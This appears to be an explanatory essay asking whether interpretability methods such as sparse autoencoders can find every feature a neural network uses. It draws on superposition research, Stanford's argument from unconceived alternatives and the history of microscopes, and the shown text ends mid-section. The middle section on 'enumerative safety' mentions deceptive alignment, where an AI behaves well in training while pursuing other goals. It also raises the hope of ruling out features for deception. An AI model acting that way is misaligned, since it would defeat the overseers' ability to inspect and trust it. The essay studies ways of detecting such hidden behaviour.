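# Can interpretability methods find every feature a neural network uses?

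## What is a feature, and what would it mean to find them all?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers do not choose the weights by hand. They supply examples and a measure of error, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the error is small. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how such a system learns but not what it learns. Interpretability is the effort to find out what it learned, and mechanistic interpretability does this by studying the network's internal computation. Its explanations usually start from an inventory of features, which are roughly the properties that a network keeps track of while it works, such as whether a passage is in French, whether a bracket is still open, or whether an image contains a curve. Researchers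 disagree about what counts as a feature, and whether the inventory could ever be complete depends on the definition.

### Layers, activations and directions

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activation, and passes that list to the next layer. A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of 512 numbers marks a point in a 512-dimensional space, where the same arithmetic applies. A direction is an arrow in that space. The dot product measures how far an activation lies along a direction. To compute it, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Two arrows at right angles have a dot product of zero, so moving an activation along one doesn't change its dot product with the other.

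Researchers became interested in directions because they often corresponded to recognizable concepts. Some networks represent each word as a list of numbers, and subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king", then adding the list for "woman", gives roughly the list for "queen". One direction seems to represent gender and another royalty. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) include this famous but disputed result among the observations that any theory of features has to explain.

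The simplest directions are the individual entries of the list, which in many layers are the outputs of single neurons. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they are the main reason nobody can list a network's features by going through its neurons one at a time.

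### Rival definitions

Some definitions limit features to properties of the input that people can understand. Elhage and colleagues reject this approach. If AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, had discovered some important chemical structure, people might well not understand it at first, but it would be odd to deny that it was a feature. The definition also makes it too easy for a list of features to count as complete, because leaving out a property that no human understands would never count as an omission.

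A second definition identifies features by their form, as directions in activation space. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) combines the two definitions by requiring that these directions correspond to interpretable concepts. Without that requirement, the definition includes properties that nobody understands, but it also includes far too many other directions, since even a two-dimensional space has infinitely many. Elhage and colleagues note that "cat" and "car" look like features while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of features, so the definition needs a rule to distinguish them. A list is then complete once it contains every direction that the rule selects, even if it omits properties that the network stores in some other form.

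The third and most demanding definition is that a feature is whatever unit the network computes with. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) uses the word in this sense when it calls the feature the fundamental unit of neural network representations. Elhage and colleagues offer a version that includes a test, defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors pass because they appear in many vision models. But Elhage and colleagues concede in a footnote that the test is little help with features that researchers only suspect, or only observe mixed with others. Under this third definition, "all the features" means every unit that plays any part in the computation, whatever form it takes and whether or not a human could name it.

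Finding every feature presupposes a single correct way to divide the network. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is one. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells, and none of these levels is the one true level. On their view, a decomposition is justified if it helps people explain, predict and intervene. If they are right, a network has a total number of features only relative to a stated way of dividing it.

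Williams and colleagues also point out that "feature" is used in two senses. Sometimes it means a part of the network, such as a direction, and sometimes a property of the world, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. The distinction matters for completeness because researchers may miss a feature either because they lack the concept for what the network tracks or because they are looking for it in the wrong kind of network part.

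Researchers are not close to agreeing on what a feature is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) interprets the term's varied uses as real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review with authors from most of the field's main groups, calls satisfying formal definitions elusive. A workable broad definition is that a feature is a property the network represents and uses in its computation. Elhage and colleagues also mention the option of calling any function of the input a feature. Without the requirement that the network use the property, the list of features would be endless for an uninteresting reason, since activations carry countless accidental patterns that nothing later in the network picks up.

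### Superposition

A network may have too many features to give each its own neuron, or even its own perpendicular direction. A layer with two dimensions, for example, has room for only two perpendicular directions. In superposition, the network stores more features than the layer has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular.

Suppose a two-dimensional layer has to track whether a passage is in French, whether it concerns chemistry and whether it concerns baseball. Give each property an arrow of length one, with 120 degrees between any two: French (1, 0), chemistry (−0.5, 0.87) and baseball (−0.5, −0.87). The activation is the sum of the arrows for the properties present, and a later layer reads each property by taking the activation's dot product with that property's arrow. Any two different arrows have a dot product of −0.5, so a French passage about neither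 subject gives a reading of 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the other two. These stray readings are called interference. Networks commonly include a ReLU, a step that replaces negative numbers with zero, and here it removes the interference.

| Present in the passage | Activation | Readings (French, chemistry, baseball) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
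| French and chemistry | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one property present, the scheme works perfectly. With two, each property reads at half strength. With three, the arrows cancel, so the activation is the same as for a passage with none of the properties. The scheme is therefore useful only if the properties rarely occur together. If they occur independently, each in one passage out of a hundred, two or more occur together in about three passages out of ten thousand, but if each occurs in half of all passages, two or more occur together half the time.

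Elhage and colleagues put the trade-off into a formula. For a network with no ReLU, the error behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where Wᵢ is the arrow for feature i, ‖Wᵢ‖ is its length and Iᵢ is how much the feature matters to the task. The first sum is the cost of leaving features out, and the second is the cost of interference. Set every importance to 1 and try the three arrows above. Nothing is left out, but six ordered pairs each cost 0.25, for a total of 1.5. Storing two features at right angles and dropping the third costs only 1. Shortening the three arrows brings their cost down to 1 at best, so superposition gains nothing. Add the ReLU, and consider inputs with one feature fully present. The negative interference now costs nothing, and the three arrows have an error of zero.

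The paper's experiments show this trade in tiny networks trained to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, a network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

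The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimension, but the number of features that a layer can hold and still recover grows more slowly. Elhage and colleagues adapt a result from signal processing: if each feature is present a fraction p of the time, then n features need a number of dimensions at least proportional to n·p·log(1/p). For features that occur once in a million inputs, that permits roughly 70,000 features per dimension, times an unknown constant. As an example of such rare features, they note that language models have learned about people with only modest public presences, including the researchers themselves, whose names presumably make up less than a millionth of the text. They also say that they often imagine an infinite supply of possible features, with importance falling towards zero. A real network can store only some of these,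 but if that picture is right, it would have a very long tail of rare and barely useful features, which are presumably the easiest to overlook.

All of this is proven only for toy networks, and "Toy Models of Superposition" says it is very unclear what carries over to real ones. Large models do have polysemantic neurons, as we would expect if they used superposition, but Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally true or merely useful.

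### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features lie in superposition, researchers need a method that can find more directions than there are dimensions. The most popular is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Bricken and colleagues trained one on 8 billion activations from a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons.

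The SAE begins with an encoder. It takes an activation x, subtracts a fixed offset b, and computes one number for each entry in its set:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a list of learned weights and cᵢ is a learned threshold. Because of the ReLU, many of these numbers can be exactly zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the entries that are not zero:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

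Each dᵢ is a direction of length one. Training adjusts all the weights, directions and offsets to lower a loss with two parts, the squared reconstruction error and a penalty on activity:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

The experimenter sets λ, which fixes how heavily activity counts against accuracy.

The three arrows show why the penalty is needed. Take the French passage, with activation (1, 0), and an SAE whose directions are exactly those arrows. The values (1, 0, 0) reconstruct the activation perfectly, but so do (2, 1, 1), because the three arrows sum to zero and adding an equal amount of each changes nothing. The penalty favors the first set, since it is λ for the first and 4λ for the second. The method therefore assumes that the values with the smallest penalty are correct, which can fail. A passage with all three properties has activation (0, 0), so the penalty is smallest when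 every value is zero, which wrongly implies that none of the properties is present.

The SAE's learned directions form its dictionary. Each entry, called a latent, consists of a direction and a rule for when it is active and how strongly. To interpret a latent, researchers look at the inputs on which it is most active and at how the output changes when they change its value. Many papers call latents "features", but Sharkey and colleagues note that the separate word exists because "feature" already refers to several different ideas. The separate word also leaves open whether a given latent matches anything the network uses. The training loss doesn't measure whether the network uses a latent. Bricken and colleagues see this as an advantage, because effects on the output play no part in training and so can serve as an independent check afterwards. They also deliberately chose a weak encoder,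 fearing that a more sophisticated algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot access from the activations.

The experimenter chooses the size of the dictionary, so it is not a count of features. For the same 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents, and larger dictionaries tend to split one latent into several finer ones. The SAE also fails to reconstruct part of each activation, and in large models that part has been big enough to matter.

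### Three ways to be finished

Discussions of finding every feature in a network conflate three goals: listing every feature, accounting for all of the network's behaviour, and understanding each feature on the list. Achieving one does not guarantee the others.

A dictionary can easily account for a network's activations without helping anyone understand them. Sharkey and colleagues observe that a dictionary made ever larger and sparser ends up with one latent for each data point. Such a dictionary would reconstruct those activations very well but explain nothing. Conversely, someone could understand every latent found so far while thousands of features remained undiscovered. Even a complete list of features would not account for the network's behaviour by itself, because an SAE describes the activations that go into and out of the network's mechanisms, while the mechanisms are in the weights.

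Bricken and colleagues give three criteria for a useful decomposition. Researchers should be able to interpret when each feature is active, interpret its effects on later computation, and explain a significant portion of what the layer does. The criteria don't require a full list of features, and one is unnecessary for many purposes. For instance, a single well-supported example is enough to show that a network has learned some property.

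### Why anyone wanted a complete list

The demand for completeness came from safety concerns. Barez and colleagues argue that testing and training on behaviour alone do not reliably prevent failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training while pursuing other goals. Behavioural tests also cannot establish that a network will *never* do something, because that claim covers inputs no one has tried.

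In a section on the strategic picture of superposition, Elhage and colleagues say they want confidence that models will never "deliberately deceive" or "manipulate", but that it is unclear how anyone could show this today. They think the ability "to identify and enumerate over all features" would be a promising tool. Their reasoning concerns circuits, the sets of connected components that carry out particular behaviours. If features are the basic units of the computation, every circuit is made of features, so being able to make statements about all features would be what they call a significant step towards saying that certain types of circuit do not exist. They add that enumeration could help with "unknown unknowns", problems that no one thought to test for, because it would in a sense cover the network's behaviour fully. In the paper's credits, they call this idea "enumerative safety" and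 attribute it to Nelson Elhage, with further articulation by Dario Amodei.

Finding all the features matters for saying what a network does not contain. A list with one feature missing is still a good basis for saying what the network contains, but the missing feature may be the one that needs to be ruled out. The list also has to cover more than the features that appear in a narrow range of situations. Elhage and colleagues reject that shortcut because claims about safety need to hold for every input the model receives, including inputs unlike its training data.

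Superposition makes it hard to list every feature a network uses. If each feature had its own neuron, listing the neurons would be enough. "Toy Models of Superposition" calls any method that makes enumeration possible a "solution to superposition" and sketches three approaches: build models without superposition, find the hidden directions after training, or combine the two. A year later, Bricken and colleagues reported that the first approach had failed for them, because even networks in which only one neuron could fire at a time had polysemantic neurons. They turned to the second approach, which is why so much of the hope for a complete list came to rest on SAEs.

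According to a footnote in the proposal, the hope is to show that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain specified circuits. Showing that no such feature exists is not quite the goal, because a model that represents the world will represent unsavoury behaviour too. The claim about circuits requires more than checking the inventory for a forbidden feature, since someone has to find every feature for deceptive behaviour, recognise it, and trace its influence.

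## Why think a network might use features nobody has conceived?

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher of science Kyle Stanford gave a general reason to distrust claims that nothing relevant has been left out, such as the claim that a list of features is complete. Scientists often accept a theory because it does better than every rival they can think of, but Stanford argued that the theory that later replaced it was typically one nobody had thought of at the time. His argument is about theories of nature, so it needs some adapting before it applies to neural networks.

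### Stanford's argument

Stanford's argument targets eliminative inference, in which investigators collect competing explanations, rule out all but one, and conclude that the remaining one is probably true. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, quotes Stanford's condition that investigators must be reasonably sure they have considered all the plausible alternatives before eliminating any.

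A dispute about light shows how the condition can fail. One theory held that light was a stream of particles, which implied that it would travel faster in water than in air. The rival theory held that light was a wave, which implied the reverse. The physicist Foucault built an apparatus to compare the speeds, and the result favoured waves. Pierre Duhem, a physicist and historian of science, replied that even a decisive refutation of the particle theory would not prove the wave theory. If one of two contradictory theorems in geometry is false, the other must be true, but light might be neither a stream of particles nor a wave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts the episode. (The encyclopedia takes its name from the university, not from Kyle Stanford.)

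Duhem pointed out that scientists may not have conceived of every serious alternative to a theory, and Stanford argued from the historical record that they usually haven't. For example, theories of motion passed from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton to contemporary physics. According to Stanford, the evidence available while each earlier theory prevailed also supported the later theories that would replace it, which no one had yet conceived. He infers that today's scientists are probably missing serious alternatives too. New evidence may decide between any two theories, but by then there will be other alternatives that nobody has conceived. The alternatives Stanford counts are ones that later scientists accepted, not far-fetched possibilities such as an evil demon who deceives everyone.

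According to the pessimistic induction, an older argument against trusting current science, present theories will probably turn out to be false because most past ones did. One can reply that present theories are far more successful. Novick and Scholl note in *Presume It Not* that this reply doesn't answer Stanford's argument, which is about theorists' abilities, because theorists today are as limited as their predecessors. They add that Stanford thinks the problem is worst in what he calls remote domains, where things are too small, too far away, too fast or too slow for people to perceive.

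### Darwin's theory of heredity

Stanford's main cases come from nineteenth-century biology, and the best known is Charles Darwin's hypothesis of pangenesis. Darwin proposed that every cell of the body sheds tiny particles, which he called gemmules. In his account, the gemmules circulate, multiply by dividing, and gather in the reproductive cells. They pass to the offspring dormant and direct its growth when they become active.

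In the theory, this one mechanism explained many observations. According to it, children resemble their parents because they receive gemmules from them, and parents can pass on changes they acquire during life because gemmules come from the whole body. Some animals regrow lost limbs because gemmules are drawn to the wound, and an ancestor's trait can reappear because gemmules can lie dormant for generations.

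In Darwin's theory of pangenesis, a father's red hair helps cause his daughter's, because cells in his hair send out the particles that build hers. Darwin did not see that the resemblance might have a common cause. In modern genetics, father and daughter both have red hair because they share genetic material, and the father's hair itself plays no part. According to Novick and Scholl, common-cause theories could explain the facts just as well, and Darwin failed to grasp this even when his contemporary Francis Galton presented one. Darwin publicly called pangenesis provisional, but in an 1868 letter he felt sure that if the theory was now "stillborn" it would one day reappear under another name.

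Stanford finds similar gaps in the theorists who followed. As Ruhmkorff summarises them, Galton overlooked the possibility that a hereditary unit's effect might depend on its relations to other units, and August Weismann did not conceive of a way for specialised cells to keep full copies of the organism's hereditary information.

However, the case is less damaging to science as a whole than to Darwin because, as Novick and Scholl show, his critics were never convinced. George Henry Lewes admired how much the theory explained but objected that all its elements were inferred. The botanist Federico Delpino complained that it multiplied unknowns, such as the existence of gemmules and their power to divide. Both wanted evidence for gemmules beyond the fact that gemmules, if real, would explain heredity. Novick and Scholl trace this demand to an old standard, the *vera causa* or "true cause" ideal,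 which requires a scientist to show that a cause exists, that it can produce the effect, and that it did so in the cases at hand.

### The argument applied to networks

In the interpretability literature, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) comes closest to Stanford's argument. It discusses "alien concepts", which a network can use but humans cannot understand. The paper proposes a "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", the conjecture that few or no alien concepts are vital to networks' behaviour, and suggests that interpretability research needs some version of this to be true. Stanford's worry is slightly different, since he asks whether researchers have thought of something rather than whether they could understand it. The following argument is a reconstruction that applies his reasoning to networks.

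1. To show that a list of a network's features is complete, researchers must rule out every other feature that might matter.
2. In practice they rule out the possibilities that they have thought of or that their methods can register.
3. This is reliable only if those possibilities include all the serious ones.
4. Scientists who study things they cannot perceive directly have repeatedly failed to think of serious possibilities.
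5. Interpretability researchers are in much the same position with neural networks.

So researchers should not call a list of features complete merely because they have looked and found nothing else. This is weaker than the conclusion that undiscovered features probably exist. Ruhmkorff uses this distinction to argue against Stanford, saying that even if people are bad at detecting tigers, that alone doesn't mean there are probably tigers nearby.

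An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a network uses some dangerous feature missing from the current list, and that a further search would find such a feature 30% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to 41%. A search that succeeded 90% of the time would have lowered it to 9%. But if the chance was 1% to begin with, even a poor search that finds nothing leaves it below 1%. Stanford's history is mostly about how good the searchers are. We can learn less from it about the starting chance, which depends on how many such features networks have.

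A developer who offers the completeness of a list of features as a reason to trust a system has to show that the network uses no others. Many philosophers think that possibilities nobody has spelled out should not disturb a well-supported theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Philip Kitcher's version of this reply, "give us a rival explanation", and then we can see whether it is serious. That reply seems fair to someone choosing which theory of light to believe, but much less fair when the developer's case depends on there being no other features.

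### What direct tests can establish

The argument does not affect many claims about networks, and the later history of heredity shows which ones. Novick and Scholl describe experiments that Oswald Avery and his colleagues reported in 1944. The group studied a bacterium with two forms, one harmless and one with an outer capsule that lets it cause pneumonia. When they exposed the harmless form to DNA extracted from the other, it developed capsules, and the change was heritable. Sceptics suspected that traces of protein in the extract were causing the change, so the group treated the extract with an enzyme that destroys DNA but not protein, and the effect disappeared. Eventually the extracts contained no more than 0.02% protein and still worked. Even then, one critic suggested that a protein caused the change and that the DNA merely protected it.

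These experiments showed that DNA can produce at least some hereditary effects. Later research found that DNA played such a large role that biologists presumed for some time it was the only basis of heredity. More recent work undermined that presumption by attributing some aspects of heredity to epigenetic marks, chemical changes that affect how genes work without altering the DNA sequence. Avery's results still hold. Novick and Scholl expect that, in general, claims that a cause exists and can produce an effect tend to last, while claims about how much of the effect it is responsible for remain open to revision, because some unknown cause may produce the same effect.

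Evidence that a particular feature exists still holds if researchers later discover other features. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) adopts a two-part test for claims that an SAE has found a human-interpretable feature. The feature must activate reliably when the concept appears in the input, and manipulating it must change the corresponding concept in the output. For example, a latent would pass if it reliably activated on French text and raising its value made the model answer in French.

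A latent's label is less certain than its observed effect. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, grants that scientists usually fail to conceive of their successors' theories, but thinks detailed causal knowledge survives anyway. Physicists from J. J. Thomson to Niels Bohr held very different theories of the electron, yet all believed in negative charge because they could manipulate charged things in systematic ways. Similarly, the French latent might turn out to track something broader, such as Romance languages, but what researchers observed when they raised its value would still hold.

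Direct tests can also mislead. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn that researchers can often read a property off a network's activations even though the network doesn't use it. They also describe experiments in which researchers ablated one component and others partly compensated. Seeing no change after an ablation is therefore poor evidence that the component does nothing.

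Enumerative safety depends on a different kind of claim, that no other relevant feature exists. Researchers have no object to manipulate to test this claim. They can only look in more places for the forms of feature they know about, and report that they found nothing.

### Unknown concepts and unknown formats

Williams and colleagues distinguish a feature's content, which is what it represents, from its vehicle, which is how the network stores or computes it. Researchers could fail to conceive of either. An unknown concept is a feature whose content no human has a concept for, such as a chemical regularity that a protein-folding system uses but chemists have not discovered. An unknown format is a way of storing or computing a feature that the interpretability method in use does not allow for, even if the content is ordinary. For example, a network might track whether a user is lying but store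 this in some form other than a direction. A feature could also be unfamiliar in both respects.

A feature that represents an unknown concept is harder to recognise than to find. An SAE can return a direction that no one has a word for. A researcher who looks at the inputs that activate it either sees no pattern or sees a familiar one that fits only some of them. The SAE has found the feature's direction, but nobody can say whether the feature is dangerous.

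Somebody eventually conceived every alternative in Stanford's history, so it is also limited to being evidence for concepts that people have not reached yet, not for concepts they could never reach. John Stuart Mill suggested that unreachable concepts might exist when he wrote in the nineteenth century of hypotheses that "our minds are unfitted to conceive". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* likewise distinguishes concepts that humans could learn with effort or a good explanation from those that are permanently alien.

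*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes coining words for machine concepts, such as a word for whatever a machine treats as a "good" answer, which people could then learn to use. If that works, people could eventually understand many concepts that are now unknown. The paper also discusses feature attribution methods, which highlight the parts of an input that influenced a network's output. In some tests, neither people nor numerical measures could tell the highlights for a trained network from those for an untrained one. Critics conclude that the methods don't work, but the paper makes the bolder suggestion that the highlights may show something humans cannot comprehend. This is possible, but the critics' explanation is simpler, because an untrained network has learned nothing. Without a further test to separate the two explanations, someone could defend almost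 any failed method by saying it had found an alien concept.

The argument is stronger for unknown formats, because someone has to conceive of a format before building a tool to look for it. An SAE describes any activation as a sum of a few directions, whether or not the network is organised that way. Information stored in another format may end up in the reconstruction error or be split across several latents. Rowbottom's *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives* extends Stanford's reasoning from theories to unconceived methods, instruments and models, as this argument requires.

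Hu and colleagues advise researchers to treat the unit of explanation, whether a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis. They observe that researchers tend to assume a phenomenon is organised at whatever level their method gave promising results. Neuroscientists once hoped to explain object recognition through single cells that respond to, say, faces. They later studied information carried jointly by many cells, and then how the activity of whole populations changes over time. In one study of the prefrontal cortex, researchers excluded the neurons that were individually selective for the task and could still read the task's variables from the rest. Anyone listing only the selective neurons would have missed that information, although the variables themselves were familiar.

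### Objections to the argument

Ruhmkorff reports an objection from two other philosophers, Forber and Godfrey-Smith, that Stanford confuses the failings of scientists with the failings of science. Most of Stanford's evidence concerns three men over about 25 years, when the scientific community was small. Others thought of what they had missed soon afterward, by historical standards. A larger community with more time should do better, even if each member is no more imaginative than Darwin. Stanford replies that the space of serious alternatives seems to have no clear boundary, so no finite search could give much confidence that it had covered the whole space. Ruhmkorff answers that Stanford's cases don't show this.

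The objection is a good answer to sweeping doubt about mature sciences, but interpretability is not yet mature. Researchers have been applying SAEs to language models for only a few years, and they have much less time to study each model before developers replace it than biologists had to study heredity. Some knowledge will carry over from one model to the next, but how much is uncertain, and a new model could use formats that its predecessors did not.

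Stanford's cases may also be unrepresentative. Votsis, in a review of the book, considers three theories of heredity too small a sample and complains that Stanford's standard for a serious rival is too low. The theories of heredity offered explanations but had little evidence behind them, so an alternative could easily do as well. Ruhmkorff also finds the sample biased, because Stanford examines theories that scientists later abandoned, and an abandoned theory will have had a better alternative still to be found. The sample leaves out theories that survived, because nobody can yet say whether they have unconceived rivals.

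These criticisms seriously weaken the claim that unconceived alternatives nearly always exist. They do less to weaken the more modest claim that scientists often overlook such alternatives when they exist, which Ruhmkorff accepts for the sake of argument. *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* objects that some of the best historical cases involve alternatives that people had conceived and rejected. Ptolemy, for example, considered whether the Earth might not be at the centre of the universe and argued against it. This adds to the problem for someone compiling a list of features, because the list will be missing formats that researchers considered and wrongly dismissed as well as those they never imagined.

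Another objection applies specifically to SAEs, which Stanford's critics were not considering. Darwin had to imagine an alternative before he could test it, but an SAE learns its dictionary without labels, so nobody has to conceive of a feature, such as one for French or for citations, before the SAE finds it.

The objection is largely correct about content, and it is the main reason to think interpretability is better placed than nineteenth-century biology. It doesn't hold for formats, because people choose the form of the dictionary in advance. People also choose the training data, and a feature that is never active on that data cannot appear in the dictionary. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity, as well as a study in which individual features varied between independently trained SAEs, although the subspaces they occupied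 were reproducible. Reproducible subspaces are somewhat reassuring, but they don't provide an inventory of features.

One might also object that nature is open-ended, while a trained network is finite. Its weights are a fixed set of numbers, and researchers can record every activation on any input they choose, so they can inspect every part of the network where a feature could be.

Exhaustive testing can rule out some kinds of ignorance. To find out whether any single neuron in a layer of 512 is essential to a behaviour on a given set of inputs, researchers can ablate each neuron in turn, which takes no imagination. But this works only for an enumerated class of candidates and a fixed set of inputs. If any group of those neurons might matter, there are 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, groups, which is too many to test. Williams and colleagues note that the field has faced critiques of its tractability.

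Knowing every number also doesn't determine how to describe them. For instance, more than one set of values for the French, chemistry and baseball arrows fitted the same activation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more general example: infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and adding points never reduces them to one. It cautions that little follows directly for science, since scientists seldom just fit curves. The analogy is weaker still for networks, because researchers already have the function the network computes. They lack the right division of that function into parts, and a complete record of the numbers is compatible with many divisions.

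### Evidence that would change the argument

A fairer historical sample would help settle how often scientists miss serious alternatives. Historians could pick a field and a date without knowing the outcome, list the theories its practitioners accepted, and count how many have since lost out to theories nobody had yet conceived, how many to theories scientists had already rejected, and how many still stand. The theories that still stand would remain a problem, since an alternative to them may yet turn up. In *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019), Ruhmkorff argues that evidence against plausible unconceived alternatives may come in the long run of science. For interpretability, that could be much too late for anyone who has to decide about a particular system.

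The assumption that interpretability researchers resemble other scientists is easier to test. One team could train networks to use particular features in unusual formats, and another team could search for those features without knowing what they were. The second team's success rate could replace the invented 30% and 90% above. It would probably overstate how well researchers find features in ordinary networks, because the first team can plant only what somebody has conceived. Ordinary research also provides evidence. Researchers have less reason to think they are missing a format if methods built on different assumptions keep recovering the same features, and more reason if each new kind of method reveals features that earlier methods could not represent.

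Researchers might not need to rely on elimination to show that an explanation is complete. They can replace part of a network with the explanation and measure how much of the behaviour is lost, which reveals an omission even if no one can say what was omitted. A very small loss across a wide range of inputs would considerably weaken the argument that the network might use features nobody has conceived. It would weaken the argument least for rare features, which might never be active on the inputs tested.

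The most useful evidence about unknown concepts would be a count of the latents that demonstrably affect a model's behaviour but nobody can explain. The Principle of Explanatory Optimism becomes more plausible if that count falls as people study the latents and coin new words for them. If the count stays high after a serious effort, some of the latents may represent alien concepts, but they may also be inaccurate fragments of ordinary features stored in a format that the SAE cannot express.

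## What does the history of scientific instruments show?

Stanford's evidence concerns theories that scientists failed to think of. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for examining something, so the history of scientific instruments may be a better guide to what it could miss. That history includes some famous surprises, but also a physicist who was off by one in a well-reasoned count of the chemical elements still undiscovered within a certain range.

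### Discoveries nobody was looking for

In the 1670s Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, a draper in Delft, was making single-lens microscopes that were up to ten times better than anyone else's, according to Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *The consolation of little animals*. In September 1674 he wrote to the Royal Society in London about cloudy water from a nearby lake. *The unseen world* (Lane, 2015) reports that he found spiral green streaks of algae in it and, among them, moving "animalcules", some of which he judged to be over a thousand times smaller than the mites on cheese rind. Henry Oldenburg, the Society's secretary, had published almost all of his earlier letters, but he published only three of the next twelve, and none that mentioned animalcules.

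Leeuwenhoek then examined rain, well water, sea water and water in which he had soaked peppercorns. The pepper water held creatures so small that a hundred in a row would not span a coarse grain of sand. He later explained that 80 such grains made an inch, so each creature was at most about three thousandths of a millimetre long, which is the size of a bacterium. He refused to describe his technique, but sent the Society eight signed statements from respectable witnesses, including a minister and a notary. The astronomer Christiaan Huygens suspected that the animalcules were illusions. The botanist Nehemiah Grew tried to reproduce the observations for the Society and failed. Robert Hooke failed twice, succeeded on his third attempt in 1677, and published his method.

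It is less clear whether anyone had already imagined such creatures. Lane calls their world "previously unimagined", but the philosopher Ian Hacking, in *Microscopes* (1983), thinks people of the time expected to find animals too small to see, and points to Queen Mab's minute coach in *Romeo and Juliet*. Both could be right, because people could expect smaller animals without having the concept of a bacterium or guessing that one drop of pepper water holds millions of them. Grew and Hooke had read the letters and knew what they were looking for, so their trouble seeing it came from the instrument and the difficulty of using it.

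X-rays are a clearer example of something nobody was looking for. At the end of the nineteenth century, Wilhelm Röntgen was working with discharge tubes, in which electrons strike a target at high speed. Egdell, Offi and Panaccione (2019) write in *Henry Moseley, X-ray Spectroscopy, the Nobel Prize and the Matteucci Medal* that he "stumbled across" a new kind of penetrating radiation. Physicists had used such tubes for years, so they had very probably been producing X-rays without noticing.

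### What a standard method leaves out

After microscopists discovered animalcules, the discovery was nearly lost. Hooke admitted that single-lens microscopes gave a clearer image, but he disliked them because they strained his eyes. Later generations also preferred two-lens microscopes, which blurred the image and added false colours. Lane says that these later microscopists could not match Leeuwenhoek's results and that some dismissed his findings. In 1800 the anatomist Xavier Bichat would not allow a microscope in his laboratory. Hacking thinks this was perfectly sensible, because the microscopes of the day mostly showed distortions they had created.

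Hacking judges that microscopes yielded few truly memorable facts until after 1860. Better optics contributed to the later discoveries, but he gives more of the immediate credit to aniline dyes. Living matter is mostly transparent, and an ordinary microscope shows only differences in how much light passes through a specimen. Staining made microbes visible. A careful microscopist in 1850 could have searched for years, found nothing new, and wrongly concluded that little remained to be found.

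Later microscopes rely on other properties. A polarising microscope shows structures that change the polarisation of light, and a phase contrast microscope turns differences in refractive index into differences in brightness. An acoustic microscope uses sound, and responds to density, viscosity and flexibility. None of them shows a structure that doesn't differ from its surroundings in the relevant property, however sharp the image is.

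Bacteriologists ran into a similar limit when they estimated the number of bacteria in a sample by spreading it on nutrient jelly and counting the colonies that grew. For soil or sea water, counting cells directly under a microscope often gives a number a hundred or more times higher. Some of the extra cells are dead, but many are living bacteria that don't grow under those conditions. When biologists later sequenced DNA taken straight from the environment, they found whole branches of microbial life that nobody had grown in a laboratory.

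### How scientists come to trust an image

An instrument can also show things that aren't there. Scientists call these artefacts, and they may come from the instrument or from how the specimen was prepared. Hacking first took up the problem in a 1981 paper, "Do We See Through a Microscope?", and his answer relies more on what microscopists do than on the theory of optics.

Hacking's main example comes from his own first experience in a laboratory. A low-powered electron microscope shows small dots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets. Richard Skaer, the biologist teaching him, expected to prove that they were artefacts. Skaer's team mounted slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed them with the electron microscope. They then chose specimens in which the dots formed striking arrangements, stained them, and photographed them with a fluorescence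 microscope, which records light that the specimen re-emits. The same dots appeared in the same places in the same lettered squares, and Skaer changed his mind within five minutes. Electron transmission and fluorescence have almost nothing in common physically, so Hacking thinks it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both produced the same false pattern.

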